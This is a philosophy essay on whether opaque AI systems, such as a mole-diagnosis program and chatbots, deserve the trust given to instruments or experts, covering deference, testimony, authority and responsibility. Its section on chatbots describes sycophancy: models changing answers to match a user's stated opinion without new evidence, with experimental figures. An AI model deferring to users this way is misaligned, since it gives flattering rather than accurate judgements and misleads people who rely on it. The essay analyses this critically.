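In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge writes that even the manufacturers of measuring devices know only some of the details of how their products work. They rely partly on rules of thumb, test measurements and practical experience. Many instruments combine parts from several manufacturers, and interactions between the parts add further uncertainty. This can happen with only a few parts, so Boge concludes that the size of the system isn't the cause. Some ignorance comes with the method of measurement itself. He bases this on a case study from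 high-energy physics in Boge and Grünke's *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, where researchers have to keep re-estimating the uncertainties of their equipment.

Boge finds much the same situation in machine learning. Engineers often adopt an algorithm because it does well on benchmarks, without knowing why it works. They also use ready-made mathematical functions that give approximate results, and the method of approximation is usually hidden from them.

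His evidence doesn't refute Duede, who never required users to understand a physical instrument. It does show that we can't distinguish AI from respectable measuring devices just by saying that nobody fully understands how it works. Boge thinks AI is still new in that people may not know what the network has found out. In one experiment he describes, a network learned to tell whether data from particle collisions involved known or new particles. Physicists make this distinction by working out quantities such as the masses of short-lived particles. When researchers removed that information from the data, the network failed, so it had probably been using the same quantities. But the researchers could run this test only because they already knew which quantities to remove. The maker of a Geiger counter may not know how every component behaves, but she knows that it detects radiation, and the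 maker of the mole program can't be that sure it detects cancer.

### Instruments that learn

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes how machine learning changes the division of work between a scientist and her instrument. On the traditional picture, the instrument produces a number by a fixed method and the scientist interprets it, judging which features matter, what is noise, and how strongly the number supports a theory. A learned instrument has some of these judgements built in through its training data, its labels and the definition of an error.

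The usual safeguards are less informative for learned instruments. Calibration means comparing an instrument's readings with known standards and correcting the difference. If a learned instrument passes, that may show only that it works on data like the test data. Replication is also harder to interpret. Two laboratories may think they are using the same instrument when their versions have had different training data or updates, so a disagreement needn't mean that either made a mistake. Computer scientists often build the programs that analyse medical images, and the clinicians who adopt these programs don't have full access to the training data or know all the ways the programs fail.

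Žliobaitė also warns that a single confidence score can hide different sorts of doubt. The program might give the mole 83% rather than 99% because the photograph is blurred, or because the training pictures included few moles like it. The doctor could fix the blur by taking a sharper photograph, but that wouldn't make up for the missing examples.

An instrument can be unaffected by its user's opinions and still reflect other people's. If the dermatologists who labelled a diagnostic program's training pictures regularly mistook one kind of harmless mole for cancer, the program will probably repeat the mistake for every doctor who uses it, whatever the doctor believes. A visual illusion persists in the same way when one line keeps looking longer than another even though the viewer knows they are equal.

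### Devices that fade from attention

When you read a thermometer, you usually think about the temperature rather than the mercury. Similarly, an experienced microscopist thinks about the cell rather than the microscope. A climber would make little progress if she questioned her rope at every move. Duede mentions the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes trust as an unquestioning attitude that people can have even towards a rope.

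According to the extended-mind thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, as described in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026), an outside resource may count as part of a person's cognitive system if it is always available, is easy to use, and does the same job as a process in her head. Meeting these conditions doesn't settle whether the resource understands anything.

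Riva (2025), in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, worries that AI systems select and filter what people see before they are aware of it. To find out how much people have come to depend on a system, he proposes letting them get used to it and then taking it away. A hospital could let its doctors use the diagnostic program for six months, have them work without it for a week, and compare that week's diagnoses with those they made before the program arrived.

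Whether an instrument fades from its user's attention depends more on the user's habits than on the device, and it happens with good and bad instruments alike. A parent may stop thinking about a thermometer that always reads half a degree too high. The habit is reasonable if somebody has checked the device and the conditions haven't changed.

### Chatbots and the user's opinion

Suppose the doctor now uploads the photograph to a chatbot and asks, "This looks harmless to me, doesn't it?" The chatbot receives her opinion together with the picture. If it answers "cancer" and she replies "Are you sure?", it may change its answer even though she has given it no new evidence. AI researchers call this tendency to go along with the user "sycophancy".

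By Dalla Riva's definition, the chatbot is still cognitively impenetrable. Its parameters don't change during the conversation, so a different question is only a different input to the same function. He shows that if a model responds identically to two situations under every possible prompt, prompting can't make it tell them apart. Retraining the model for a particular task changes the function, which Dalla Riva counts as cognitive penetration.

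This definition suits his purposes, but it doesn't answer the doctor's question. Clever Hans would also qualify as impenetrable, as long as he learned nothing between sums. When you look at the Müller-Lyer lines, the light comes in through your eyes, while your knowledge that the lines are equal comes from somewhere else, so we can ask whether that knowledge affects what you see. A chatbot, by contrast, receives the evidence and the user's opinion in the same input, and whether it gives the opinion too much weight depends on its training.

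In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) measured how hints affect a model's answers about pictures. He drew 300 new images of 25 classical illusions. Some showed the usual illusion, some showed a reversed form, and some were controls without the parts that create the illusion. He asked eight versions of a question about each image. One made a false statement, such as that the bottom line was slightly longer, and then asked which line looked longer "even so". Others asked a neutral question, named the illusion or gave the true answer. He tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with step-by-step thinking on and off. With three wordings of each version and 16 repetitions, he collected 460,800 answers.

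When Sonnet picked a side on the control images, it picked the one the false statement favoured 84% of the time, though Watanabe had chosen that side at random. With thinking turned off, Haiku tended to pick the opposite side, perhaps because the words "even so" suggested a contrast.

The illusions were much harder to override. For these, the false statement always favoured the side opposite to the illusion, yet 81% to 87% of the answers that picked a side went with the illusion. Even when correctly told that the lines were equal, Sonnet with thinking chose the illusion's side in 85% of the answers that picked one.

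This looks like human impenetrability, but the models may have learned how people *describe* famous illusions. In the Kanizsa figure, for example, notched discs seem to form a triangle. The models reported a triangle in at least 90% of cases even when the notches faced outwards and people wouldn't see one. When Watanabe asked which line was *actually* longer, Haiku gave the illusion answer in only 13% of cases without thinking and 3% with thinking, and Sonnet in under 1%. Watanabe says he can't tell from his data whether the models have something like human perception or have learned what people say.

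The results for the control images are the most relevant to the doctor. They suggest that an unsupported remark can sway a model when the picture doesn't strongly suggest one answer, and a borderline mole may be such a case. But the questions that contained a false statement asked only how things looked. Watanabe also started a new conversation each time and didn't test what happens when a user objects to an answer.

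A chatbot's agreement is weaker evidence if the chatbot tends to defer to its user. Suppose that a chatbot calls 80% of harmless moles harmless, but also calls 20% of cancerous ones harmless. By the rule that Goldman used for experts, the answer "harmless" multiplies the odds that the mole is harmless by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Now suppose that the doctor gives her opinion first, and that the chatbot repeats it half the time and otherwise answers as before. If she has said "harmless", it will agree in 90% of harmless cases and 60% of cancerous ones, so its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If it always repeated her opinion, its agreement would be no evidence at all.

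It is sometimes reasonable for a chatbot to change its answer when a doctor disagrees, because her opinion is some evidence, and a human colleague might well give it weight. But she already has her own opinion and wants a second one. If she counts the chatbot's agreement as independent support, she counts her own view twice. She can avoid this by asking for a diagnosis before she says what she thinks. If she later objects, she should give the chatbot facts, such as how long the patient has had the mole.

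### Which claim holds for which device

| Device | The user's opinion can't change the output | The user can't understand the process | A skilled user stops noticing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | True once it is in place | False | Usually true |
| Microscope | True of the image, but not of the user's report | False, though many users never learn the optics | True with practice |
| Pocket calculator | True once the sum is entered | False for the arithmetic | Usually true |
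| Simulation | True once it is running, but not while people build it | False for the principles, true for the full set of steps | Less likely, because its results need interpretation |
| Chatbot | False | Largely true, even for its builders | Possible, but it depends on the user |

In the original sense of the term, then, a thermometer is cognitively impenetrable and a chatbot is not, although people understand the thermometer far better. The doctor's diagnostic program is like the thermometer in that what she thinks doesn't affect its output, at least if she keeps the ruler out of the image, but nobody can tell her what the program has learned, which is also true of the chatbot.

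## The argument that opaque machines deserve the trust given to opaque experts

The doctor can't follow the program's reasoning any more than her patient can follow hers. If she tells him that his mole needs a biopsy because its pigment network is irregular, he can't judge whether that is a good reason. He agrees anyway, and most people would call him sensible. If he is, it would seem sensible for the doctor to trust the program in the same way.

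Ross (2022) turned this thought into an argument in *AI and the expert*. Ethicists were disputing whether AI faced a double standard. Some complained that regulators wanted more transparency from machines than anyone needs, and others replied that machines ought to meet a higher standard than people. Both sides compared machines with ordinary people, who usually have to explain a serious decision in terms that others can understand. Ross thinks experts are a better comparison, because nobody expects them to explain their decisions this way. People leave their homes when meteorologists forecast a hurricane, and live near nuclear power plants that engineers consider safe, though they can't check either judgement. She writes that an expert's reasoning is a "black box" to nearly everyone else.

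To defer to someone is to accept her judgement instead of working the matter out yourself. In outline, Ross argues:

1. Laypeople can't follow the reasoning behind an expert's judgement.
2. They may still reasonably defer to the expert.
3. Some opaque AI systems stand in the same relation to their users, in the respects that make it reasonable to defer to an expert.
4. Users may therefore reasonably defer to those systems.

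### When it is reasonable to defer

Ross supports the second premise with John Hardwig's 1985 argument that a layperson can have better reason to believe an expert than to believe her own conclusions. Ross takes three conditions from Hardwig and adapts them to machines.

| Layperson and expert | User and AI system |
|---|---|
| The layperson hasn't done the reasoning herself | Neither people nor transparent programs have done the task on the scale planned for the AI |
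| She isn't capable of doing it | Transparent programs can't, in practice, do the task |
| She can't assess the evidence or understand how it supports the verdict | Nobody can explain the AI satisfactorily in the time the task allows |

The rewritten conditions are strict, and Ross expects many existing uses of opaque AI to fail them. The doctor's program may be one. Dermatologists have always examined moles one at a time, so a clinic that sees a few a week would probably fail the first condition, while a health service that wanted to screen ten million photographs a year might pass. The second condition is harder to judge. Ross quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that she had not yet found a high-stakes task that required a complete black box. Ross replies that nothing guarantees a transparent program will always do as well.

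A bigger problem is that the conditions concern only the person who defers. A man who consults an astrologer meets all three, since he hasn't drawn up his own horoscope, doesn't know how to, and can't assess the astrologer's evidence. The conditions explain why someone might need to defer, but they don't show that the source is any good. Hardwig himself required the layperson to have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, so the second premise holds only for experts whom the layperson has some reason to think competent.

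Ross finds this ground in institutions. Patients trust doctors because medical boards examine and license them and can take the licence away. One of her section headings reads "If I knew what you know, I would not need to trust you". In her view, people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, and other signs might serve the same purpose.

But medical boards have earned their own reputation over a long time, and Ross admits that opaque AI has only a short and chequered past. She tentatively suggests measuring a network's history in epochs rather than years. An epoch is one pass through the training examples, so even a new network may have completed many. This doesn't seem to help. A doctor with twenty years' experience has seen thousands of new patients and found out what happened to many of them. A network that goes through the same 100,000 photographs fifty times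 has still seen only that many, and after too many passes it may start to memorise them, which makes it worse at judging new ones.

Ross doesn't propose letting machines decide by themselves. Where a decision could do serious harm, she would first ask whether a transparent process could do the task equally well, and then whether the benefits of success outweigh the harms of failing and of not doing the task at all. She wants people to make these value judgements and to watch for biased results. But she thinks refusing to use an opaque program is also an ethical choice, and one that can hurt people, for example if the program could prevent famines by predicting crop failures.

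### The shop clerk's till

Philosophers of computer simulation had a similar dispute some years earlier, starting from Tyler Burge's account of entitlement. Suppose a mathematician on line 40 of a proof uses a result she remembers from line 3. On Burge's view, her memory only preserves the earlier line, so the proof doesn't need the extra premise that her memory is reliable. His principle about testimony conflicts with the view of David Hume's followers, who think we may believe others only because we have observed that they are usually right.

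In 2014 the philosophers Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms extended this to computers. They considered a shop clerk who enters prices into a till and charges the total it shows. The till is opaque to him, but he is entitled to rely on it if he only wants to know what the prices add up to. The store manager wants customers to pay for what is actually in their baskets, so he has to make sure that the till works properly. Even so, he may be entitled to rely on the company that supplies it.

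Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, reject entitlement as a basis for trusting simulations. They argue that science has stricter norms than everyday life, and that trust in a simulation needs empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. Without these, they hold, a simulation is little more than speculation. In his dissertation, Alvarado gives the everyday example of a driver with a green light, who is entitled to expect that the car on the crossing road will stop, although she knows nothing about its driver or its brakes. She loses this entitlement if she sees the other car swerving. Alvarado accepts this as a rule for driving, but he doesn't think any device has ever properly become a scientific instrument this way. He also denies that a simulation conveys its content unaltered, as memory does in Burge's account,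 or that it is itself a source of expert testimony.

The two sides are partly talking about different people. The clerk relies on the manager, and the manager relies on the company, whose engineers entered sums with known answers and checked the totals. If nobody had ever done this, we might not blame the clerk for believing the till, but he would be right only by luck. So the clerk doesn't need the kind of evidence that Symons and Alvarado demand, but his entitlement to believe the till seems to depend on other people having it.

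The doctor is in a worse position than the clerk because a program that diagnoses melanoma is much harder to test than a till, whose sums anyone can check by hand. She may also have noticed a warning sign, like the swerving of the car. Once she suspects that a ruler in the picture raises the program's score, she can no longer claim to be entitled to believe the score for pictures with rulers.

### Opaque to whom?

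The philosopher Eloïse Boisseau rejected the whole comparison in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Synthese*. According to PhilPeople, where philosophers list their work, she disputes the idea that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" to which non-experts owe the same blind trust, just because both are somewhat opaque.

A good reason to agree with her comes from Humphreys's definition of opacity, on which a process is opaque to a particular person. The doctor's reasoning is opaque to her patient, but a dermatologist can ask her what she saw, look at the same mole, and tell her that she has mistaken a hair for pigment. The patient can't check her reasoning, but he knows that she works among people who can, so his trust isn't entirely blind. The program's users don't have this assurance, because even its engineers can't follow it.

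Ian Bell defends the comparison in his master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. He includes opacity in a long table of similarities between people and AI systems, but he calls the opacity of an expert's reasoning "justificatory" and that of an AI system "explanatory". A patient can hear a doctor's reasons without being able to tell whether they are good, whereas nobody knows what led to the program's result. This difference seems to matter more than the table suggests, because the patient could get round the first kind of opacity by asking another doctor, but he couldn't learn from a second opinion what the program was reacting to.

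Still, experts cannot always check each other's reasoning. An experienced dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance and struggle to say how. Ramanujan often had no proof to show his colleagues. In such cases other experts can only compare the answer with their own or wait to see whether it turns out right. They can do both with a machine's answer too. So the first premise is true of laypeople, but it leaves out a difference between experts and machines that is large in some fields and small in others.

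### Reasons that commit the person who gives them

Some philosophers argue that people are no more transparent than machines, even to themselves. They often cite a psychology experiment in which participants looked at two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had never made. These philosophers conclude that if human explanations are this unreliable, it is unfair to demand better ones from a machine.

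Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that giving a reason not only reports what went on in your head but also commits you to acting consistently with it. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of work experience, and then hires someone with even less. Her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency rather than conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. Because she can expect this, she has a motive to stick to the reason she gave. That reason may therefore become a good guide to her later decisions, even if it explained the first one poorly.

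Follow-up experiments support him. When people who had been tricked chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the face they had defended rather than the one they had originally preferred. In another study, researchers misled participants about which of two opposite political claims they had agreed with. Many accepted the false report and still held the changed opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

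A program's explanation has no such effect on the program. LIME, the technique that fits a simple formula to an opaque program's behaviour, might report that the mole scored 83% because of its border, but that report doesn't make the network judge the next mole by its border. Peters worries that explanations like this mislead people, because they sound like the reasons a person would give and so raise the same expectations. He argues only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent because people regulate themselves, and he allows that machines may be more trustworthy overall.

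This difference is real, but it can do harm as well as good. The people in the experiments became consistent by keeping a preference they had been tricked into. A doctor who has publicly defended a bad rule about moles may likewise apply it more faithfully afterwards. Her reasons make her more predictable, but they make her more likely to be right only by giving her colleagues something to criticise.

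A reason that a chatbot gives can influence what it writes later in the same conversation, because its earlier replies are part of the input for its next one. But if the doctor starts a new conversation about the next mole, that reason is normally no longer in the input, and criticizing the chatbot for contradicting it would not make the chatbot more careful next time.

Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* starts from the widely accepted view that scientists depend on networks of trust. A biologist who uses a statistician's results trusts the statistician to take responsibility for them. Koskinen thinks opaque AI breaks these networks, because no person can take responsibility for the workings of something nobody understands. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) agrees that science needs trust between people but denies that opacity prevents people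 from taking responsibility for AI. He also thinks Koskinen overlooks similarities between human and machine opacity.

Peters seems to be right that people can take responsibility, if we are clear about what they are responsible for. A laboratory director can take responsibility for a blood test whose chemistry she doesn't fully understand. She can say that her staff compared it with known samples last month and that she will withdraw it if it starts to fail. The makers of the mole program could give the same assurances. But they can't explain why the program gave this patient 83%, whereas a doctor can usually say at least something about why she suspects cancer.

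### What a novice can find out about a machine

If a layperson needs some ground for thinking an expert competent, then the third premise is true only if users can have similar grounds for thinking a machine competent. Goldman's five kinds of evidence are a natural test of whether they can. Bell thinks three of them carry over to machines: agreement among sources, signs of bias and track record.

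Arguments are weak evidence of a person's expertise, since a quack can be fluent, and even weaker evidence of a machine's. The diagnostic program gives no arguments, and a chatbot can write fluently about nearly anything, so its fluency about moles is little evidence of how accurate it is about them.

Agreement between systems is more promising. Ross suggests that there may be no better way to establish that an opaque system is trustworthy than to build several, with different designs and different training data, and see whether they agree. The different training data is essential. Suppose two programs each classify 80% of cancerous moles and 20% of harmless ones as cancerous. If their mistakes are unrelated, their agreement that a mole is cancerous multiplies the odds of cancer by 16, as it did for Goldman's two independent experts. Now suppose they were trained on the same photographs,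 and that this makes the second program copy the first's answer three times out of four, whether or not the mole is cancerous, and answer independently the rest of the time. Both will then classify 76% of cancerous moles and 16% of harmless ones as cancerous, so their agreement multiplies the odds by only 4.75, compared with 4 for one program alone.

It is usually easier to find out where two doctors trained than where two companies got their data. Even separate collections of photographs can share labelling mistakes.

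For appraisals by third parties, Ross points to standards bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and to European legislation that was still a proposal when she wrote. She leaves open what a successful system of certificates for AI would look like. One difficulty is that an exam tests only a small sample of what a doctor needs to know. Examiners assume that people who can answer the sample questions can usually do the rest too. That assumption comes from long experience with people and may fail for a network that learned to look for rulers. A certificate may also stop applying when the company updates the program.

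Programs can be biased too, though in a different way from human experts. A program has no career or financial interests, though its makers may. Bell compares an expert's bias with gaps in a system's training data. If the training photographs came mostly from people with pale skin, the program may do badly on everyone else. In one way a program is easier to investigate than a doctor, because a doctor would remember a mole they had already seen. A tester can show the program the same mole a thousand times, with and without a ruler, on lighter and darker skin, and record every change in the score.

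A track record is the best evidence for machines, as Goldman thought it was for people, and machines can build one much faster. A tester can run the program on 10,000 old cases in an afternoon. The result is less reliable if some of the answers used to score the program are wrong, and less relevant to the doctor if the old cases differ from the doctor's own.

A user can have evidence about a machine that is as good as a patient's evidence about a doctor, or better. But most of the user's evidence comes from testing, which doesn't require the machine to be like an expert or to be called one.

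### An authority that may not be an expert

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the analogy against Boisseau. They say it was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, and never that AI is an expert. They argue that her objections fail once this is clear.

Ross presents the argument slightly differently from Majszak and Sartori. She asks when we should consider an opaque model an expert, and she takes from Hardwig the idea that experts are people who have carried out a "sustained, prolonged, and systematic" inquiry. She sees no special difficulty in saying the same of a network that searches for patterns in data. Majszak and Sartori's version is therefore better read as an improvement on her argument than as a description of it. It is an improvement because a doctor using the model needs to know whether it is an authority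 for her, not whether it is an expert. In Croce's example, a grandmother is an authority for her grandson without being an expert.

However, "authority" means little if the conditions for it are too easy to meet. The philosopher Rico Hauswald has proposed a definition that would cover machines. As Bell summarises it, an authority is anything that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that you should believe it. Bell objects that the rings of a tree would then be an authority on the tree's age. He also objects to Ori Freiman's new concept of "AI-testimony", which requires that no human be directly involved in producing the output. Suppose a student has several chatbots each write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the best one. Her professor recognises it as a chatbot's work but learns something from it about Soviet media. Because the student chose the essay,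 it might not count as AI-testimony.

Bell suggests keeping the old concepts unchanged and treating an AI system as a *model* of a human testifier, much as a scientist might study a system through a similar one that she understands better. You ask what would be true if the source were a person, then check whether it is also true of the machine. Bell adapts the test for this from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The person and the machine must have similar observable features, those features must give the person the property you are interested in, and there must be no known difference that would stop them from giving the machine the same property.

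A good track record is a reason to trust a program as well as a doctor. A doctor who has usually been right is a better source for that reason. A program can also have usually been right, and its lack of intentions doesn't make its past successes count for less. A patient may also believe his doctor partly because she has no motive to lie, but this reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no sincerity.

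The method can also correct a bad translation. Bell applies it to Ross's argument and finds that Hardwig's first condition, translated word for word, would let people defer to a machine whenever no person or transparent program had done the task, even if the task was so easy that they should do it themselves. You then go back to the human case, look for what the translation left out, and try again. You can also adjust the imaginary person to match the machine. For a chatbot that talks to patients without emotion, Bell would imagine a nurse who does the same.

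Bell concedes that his method suits questions about the role a system plays better than questions about how its makers built it. This is a bigger concession than it sounds. He lists training data among the things that have no human counterpart, and he thinks such differences don't affect the problem of choosing between two AI systems, but shared training data reduced the value of agreement from 16 to 4.75. Imagining two doctors would lead you to ask whether they were independent, but you would have to know about the programs to answer.

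Majszak and Sartori also suggest that AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. People already come close to being both. A hospital can ask a radiologist to explain her reading of a scan, and it can also test her as it would a device, by comparing a thousand of her readings with later biopsies. Unlike the program, though, she is answerable for her readings even while the hospital tests her, and calling the program an expert as well as an instrument wouldn't make it answerable too.

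A more modest version of Ross's argument survives. A person may rely on a source she can't follow if she has good reason to think that competent people have tested it on cases like hers and will act if it goes wrong. Some opaque programs meet this condition, so people may rely on them, though the argument doesn't support trust in the stronger sense. The comparison with experts shows that opacity alone can't rule a source out, since otherwise a patient would be wrong to believe his doctor. But it gives no reason to believe a machine, because astrologers are opaque to their clients too.

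Before the doctor relies on the program, she should find out who tested this version and whether they used photographs from clinics like hers. If the answers are good, she can order the biopsy based on the score. But if the patient asks why the score indicates cancer, she can only tell him how often the program has been right.

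## What an accurate machine may lack as an expert

Suppose a careful trial shows that the mole program is right more often than the dermatologists at a good hospital. Many people would still hesitate to call it an expert. Philosophers who share this hesitation have suggested that the program doesn't understand moles, that nobody can hold it answerable for what it reports, and that it has no standard of its own for telling right answers from wrong ones.

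### Understanding

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject the idea that high accuracy makes an AI system an expert whose predictions people have a duty to rely on. They work within virtue epistemology, which judges a belief partly by the intellectual abilities of the person who holds it. An archer who hits the target through skill deserves credit that she wouldn't deserve if a gust of wind had corrected a bad shot, and virtue epistemologists think of knowledge in much the same way. In outline, the argument is:

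1. An expert must have the right relation to understanding and must show intellectual abilities.
2. AI systems have no such relation to understanding and show no such abilities.
3. An AI system is therefore not an expert, however accurate it is.

Croce's ski instructor, who memorized 10,000 physiology answers, is a weak example for the first premise. He can't answer questions that aren't on his list, whereas testers judge the program on moles that weren't in its training pictures. A program that reacts only to rulers is a better example. It could do very well on new photographs from the same clinics, but nobody would say it understood moles, because it would also rate a freckle as more likely to be cancer if you laid a ruler beside it. A dermatologist, by contrast, knows which changes in the picture should alter her diagnosis.

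Ramanujan was an expert who often couldn't show why his results were true, which is a difficulty for the first premise. A defender can answer that he had extraordinary intellectual abilities even where he had no proof. That seems right, but the argument then depends more on abilities than on understanding, and the defender needs a reason to deny that sorting new moles correctly is an ability. One possible reason is that the network's performance is the work of the people who trained it, whereas the archer's skill is her own. But the archer was also trained, by a coach, and her skill still belongs to her.

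### An expert made of a person and a machine

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine still give AI a part in expertise. They draw on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that people and their equipment can together do thinking that none of them does alone. The standard example is Edwin Hutchins's study of a navy ship, where sailors on deck passed compass bearings to a colleague who plotted the ship's position on a chart. They argue that a person who successfully "appropriates" an AI system forms a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. Questions about trust in AI should then be about this hybrid.

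A doctor who reads 83% off the screen and passes it on has hardly appropriated the program. She has a better claim to have done so if she knows that a ruler in the photograph can skew the result and can tell when a mole is unlike those in the trial. Even then, if the program detects a sign of cancer that no dermatologist has noticed, neither she nor the program understands that sign.

The doctor, who understands moles, can also make the pair less accurate than the program alone. Suppose the program misclassifies 50 moles out of 1,000, and the doctor overrules it 40 times. If the program was wrong in 30 of those cases, the pair makes 30 mistakes. If it was wrong in only 10, the pair makes 70.

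Some research has found that people working with AI outperform both people and AI working alone. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) cites this work but objects that many enthusiasts assume AI adds its strengths without changing the person who uses it. The paper argues that without good norms for using AI, people may gradually lose reflective knowledge, which is roughly the knowledge they can give reasons for. A doctor who has accepted a program's scores for ten years may no longer be able to tell when to reject one.

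### Authority without understanding

The philosopher Rico Hauswald thinks a machine can be an authority without understanding anything. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out the argument whose conclusion Hauswald wants to avoid. According to this argument, an authority must know or understand much more than a novice does, and knowledge and understanding require beliefs. Large language models have no beliefs, so they can't be authorities. Yet people seem to deal with chatbots much as novices deal with authorities. Hauswald sees three possible responses: deny that language models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority.

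He changes the definition so that you defer to a language model when you treat its outputs as signs of what is true, strong enough for you to believe what they suggest. The outputs are suitable signs if they are reliably connected with the truth. Bell objects that tree rings would then count as authorities. This objection has some force, but less against functional views that also require an authority to be helpful, because tree rings don't answer questions.

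Mizrahi objects that language models are "bullshit machines" whose output deserves no epistemic respect. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" We distrust people who don't care about the truth because little else is likely to keep them truthful. But a thermometer's construction keeps it accurate without any concern for truth, and testing can show whether a chatbot's training does the same.

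The two sides are closer than they sound, because one mostly denies that the machine has expertise, while the other claims that it has authority. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine allow AI "weak authority" in certain contexts. That may be all the doctor needs for an ordinary mole, but she would want the understanding that the machine lacks if the mole were unlike any in the trial.

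### Systems that explain and defend their answers

The mole program produces a number and can't defend it, whereas a chatbot can at least try. The doctor can ask it which feature of the mole suggests cancer, what else could cause that feature, and what finding would make cancer less likely. Examiners ask medical students the same kinds of questions to find out whether they have understood the subject or memorized it. If a chatbot answers well about cases that aren't in any textbook, defenders of the second premise can no longer support it by pointing to what AI systems fail to do. They would have to say what else understanding requires, perhaps consciousness.

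They might reply that a chatbot was trained on so much medical writing that an examiner can't easily find a question that didn't appear there in some form. They might also point out that its explanation may have played no part in producing its diagnosis, but this doesn't by itself show that the chatbot understands nothing about medicine. The people who defended a photograph they had never chosen were also wrong about their own reasons, and nobody concludes that they understood nothing about faces.

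Sycophancy is a more serious problem. A dermatologist who understands why a mole is suspicious will keep her diagnosis when a colleague frowns, but change it when he points out that the dark patch is ink. Testers could measure how often a chatbot changes a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason, and how often it changes a wrong answer when a user supplies a relevant fact. If it changes its answer equally often in both cases, its fluent explanations are poor evidence of understanding.

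### Who answers for what a machine reports

Mizrahi also argues that if language models can't take responsibility for their outputs, they don't deserve the respect due to an authority. This argument would apply even to a perfectly reliable chatbot.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, make a similar case, starting from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting is an action. When you assert that the house is on fire, you commit yourself to its being true, and you owe people reasons if they ask. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire but isn't about to grab his favourite toy and run. He can't really mean it, because he doesn't grasp what follows from it.

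Sparrow and Flenady add the premise, accepted by most writers on AI ethics, that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible. They argue that responsibility makes sense only where remorse and punishment do, and that we have no idea what it would be for something like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. If assertion requires responsibility, machines assert nothing. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them.

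This conclusion seems too strong. Tree rings give you a reason to believe that a tree is eighty years old, and nobody is responsible for the rings. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that somebody has to vouch for the rule that one ring means one year. But people can vouch for the mole program in the same way, by testing it. Its score is then evidence, even though the program isn't responsible for anything.

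Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, look for a middle position. They start from cases that philosophers tend to push aside, such as automated announcements in airports and railway stations. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls these "fake testimony", although she accepts that a traveller who finds out that the voice is automated has no less reason to believe it. Freiman and Miller call them *quasi-testimony*. Something a machine puts into words is quasi-testimony in a given context if and only if:

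- its makers designed the machine to produce it in a way that people experience as sufficiently like testimony;
- it conforms to a norm that depends on, or closely resembles, the norm for human testimony in that context.

The date printed on a photograph qualifies, but an MRI image doesn't, because it isn't linguistic, and neither does a measurement that needs interpretation. An output such as "Melanoma, 83%" probably qualifies, since the measuring is hidden and anyone can read the result.

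The philosophers Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler had proposed a stricter test, on which a machine can assert something only if it is capable of insincerity. Some machines would pass, since a call centre's system may announce that you are third in line because its designers think this number will keep you waiting, and car makers design speedometers to show more than the true speed. A system that makes simple gate announcements would fail, but Freiman and Miller see no good reason why the same words from the same loudspeaker should be an assertion when an employee speaks them and not when a computer produces them.

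Freiman and Miller still stop short of calling it full testimony, because they see four differences between machines and people. In 2020, machines weren't playful, and they kept to scripts and familiar contexts. They made mistakes no person would make, as when a payment system charged a driver 81 billion dollars for a tank of petrol. They also had no moral worth. Freiman and Miller expected these differences to last as long as machines were digital and ran code, though they allowed that they might be proved wrong. They were wrong about the first two, since chatbots now joke and can discuss nearly anything. But better performance wouldn't obviously give machines moral worth.

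Freiman's later paper, *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024), traces the view that machines can't fully testify to three common assumptions: a testifier must intend to tell people something, others must be able to judge her as a rational and responsible agent, and people must be able to trust her in the strong sense. He agrees that machines meet none of these conditions. But he accepts that people form beliefs by talking to machines, since he changed his own views on affirmative action after a conversation with ChatGPT. He proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, so that philosophers can study such cases and direct questions of intention, responsibility and trust to the people and institutions behind the machine. He leaves open how to divide the responsibility among them.

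Goldberg sees a limit to what those people can answer for. When a father takes his daughter's temperature, the makers of the thermometer may have vouched for the device in general, but they haven't vouched for this reading of 38.2°C. Freiman and Miller reply that human speakers don't always vouch for what they pass on either. In their example, inspired by a film, a constable on patrol asks a paperboy how his wife Betty is. The question reaches her through two other people, and the answer "She's fine" comes back the same way. If the constable protests that she was ill that morning, the boy can fairly say he is only passing on what he heard. The reply counts against Goldberg's general claim, but it doesn't help the doctor much, because Betty knows how she feels, while nobody behind the 83% figure knows whether the mole is cancerous.

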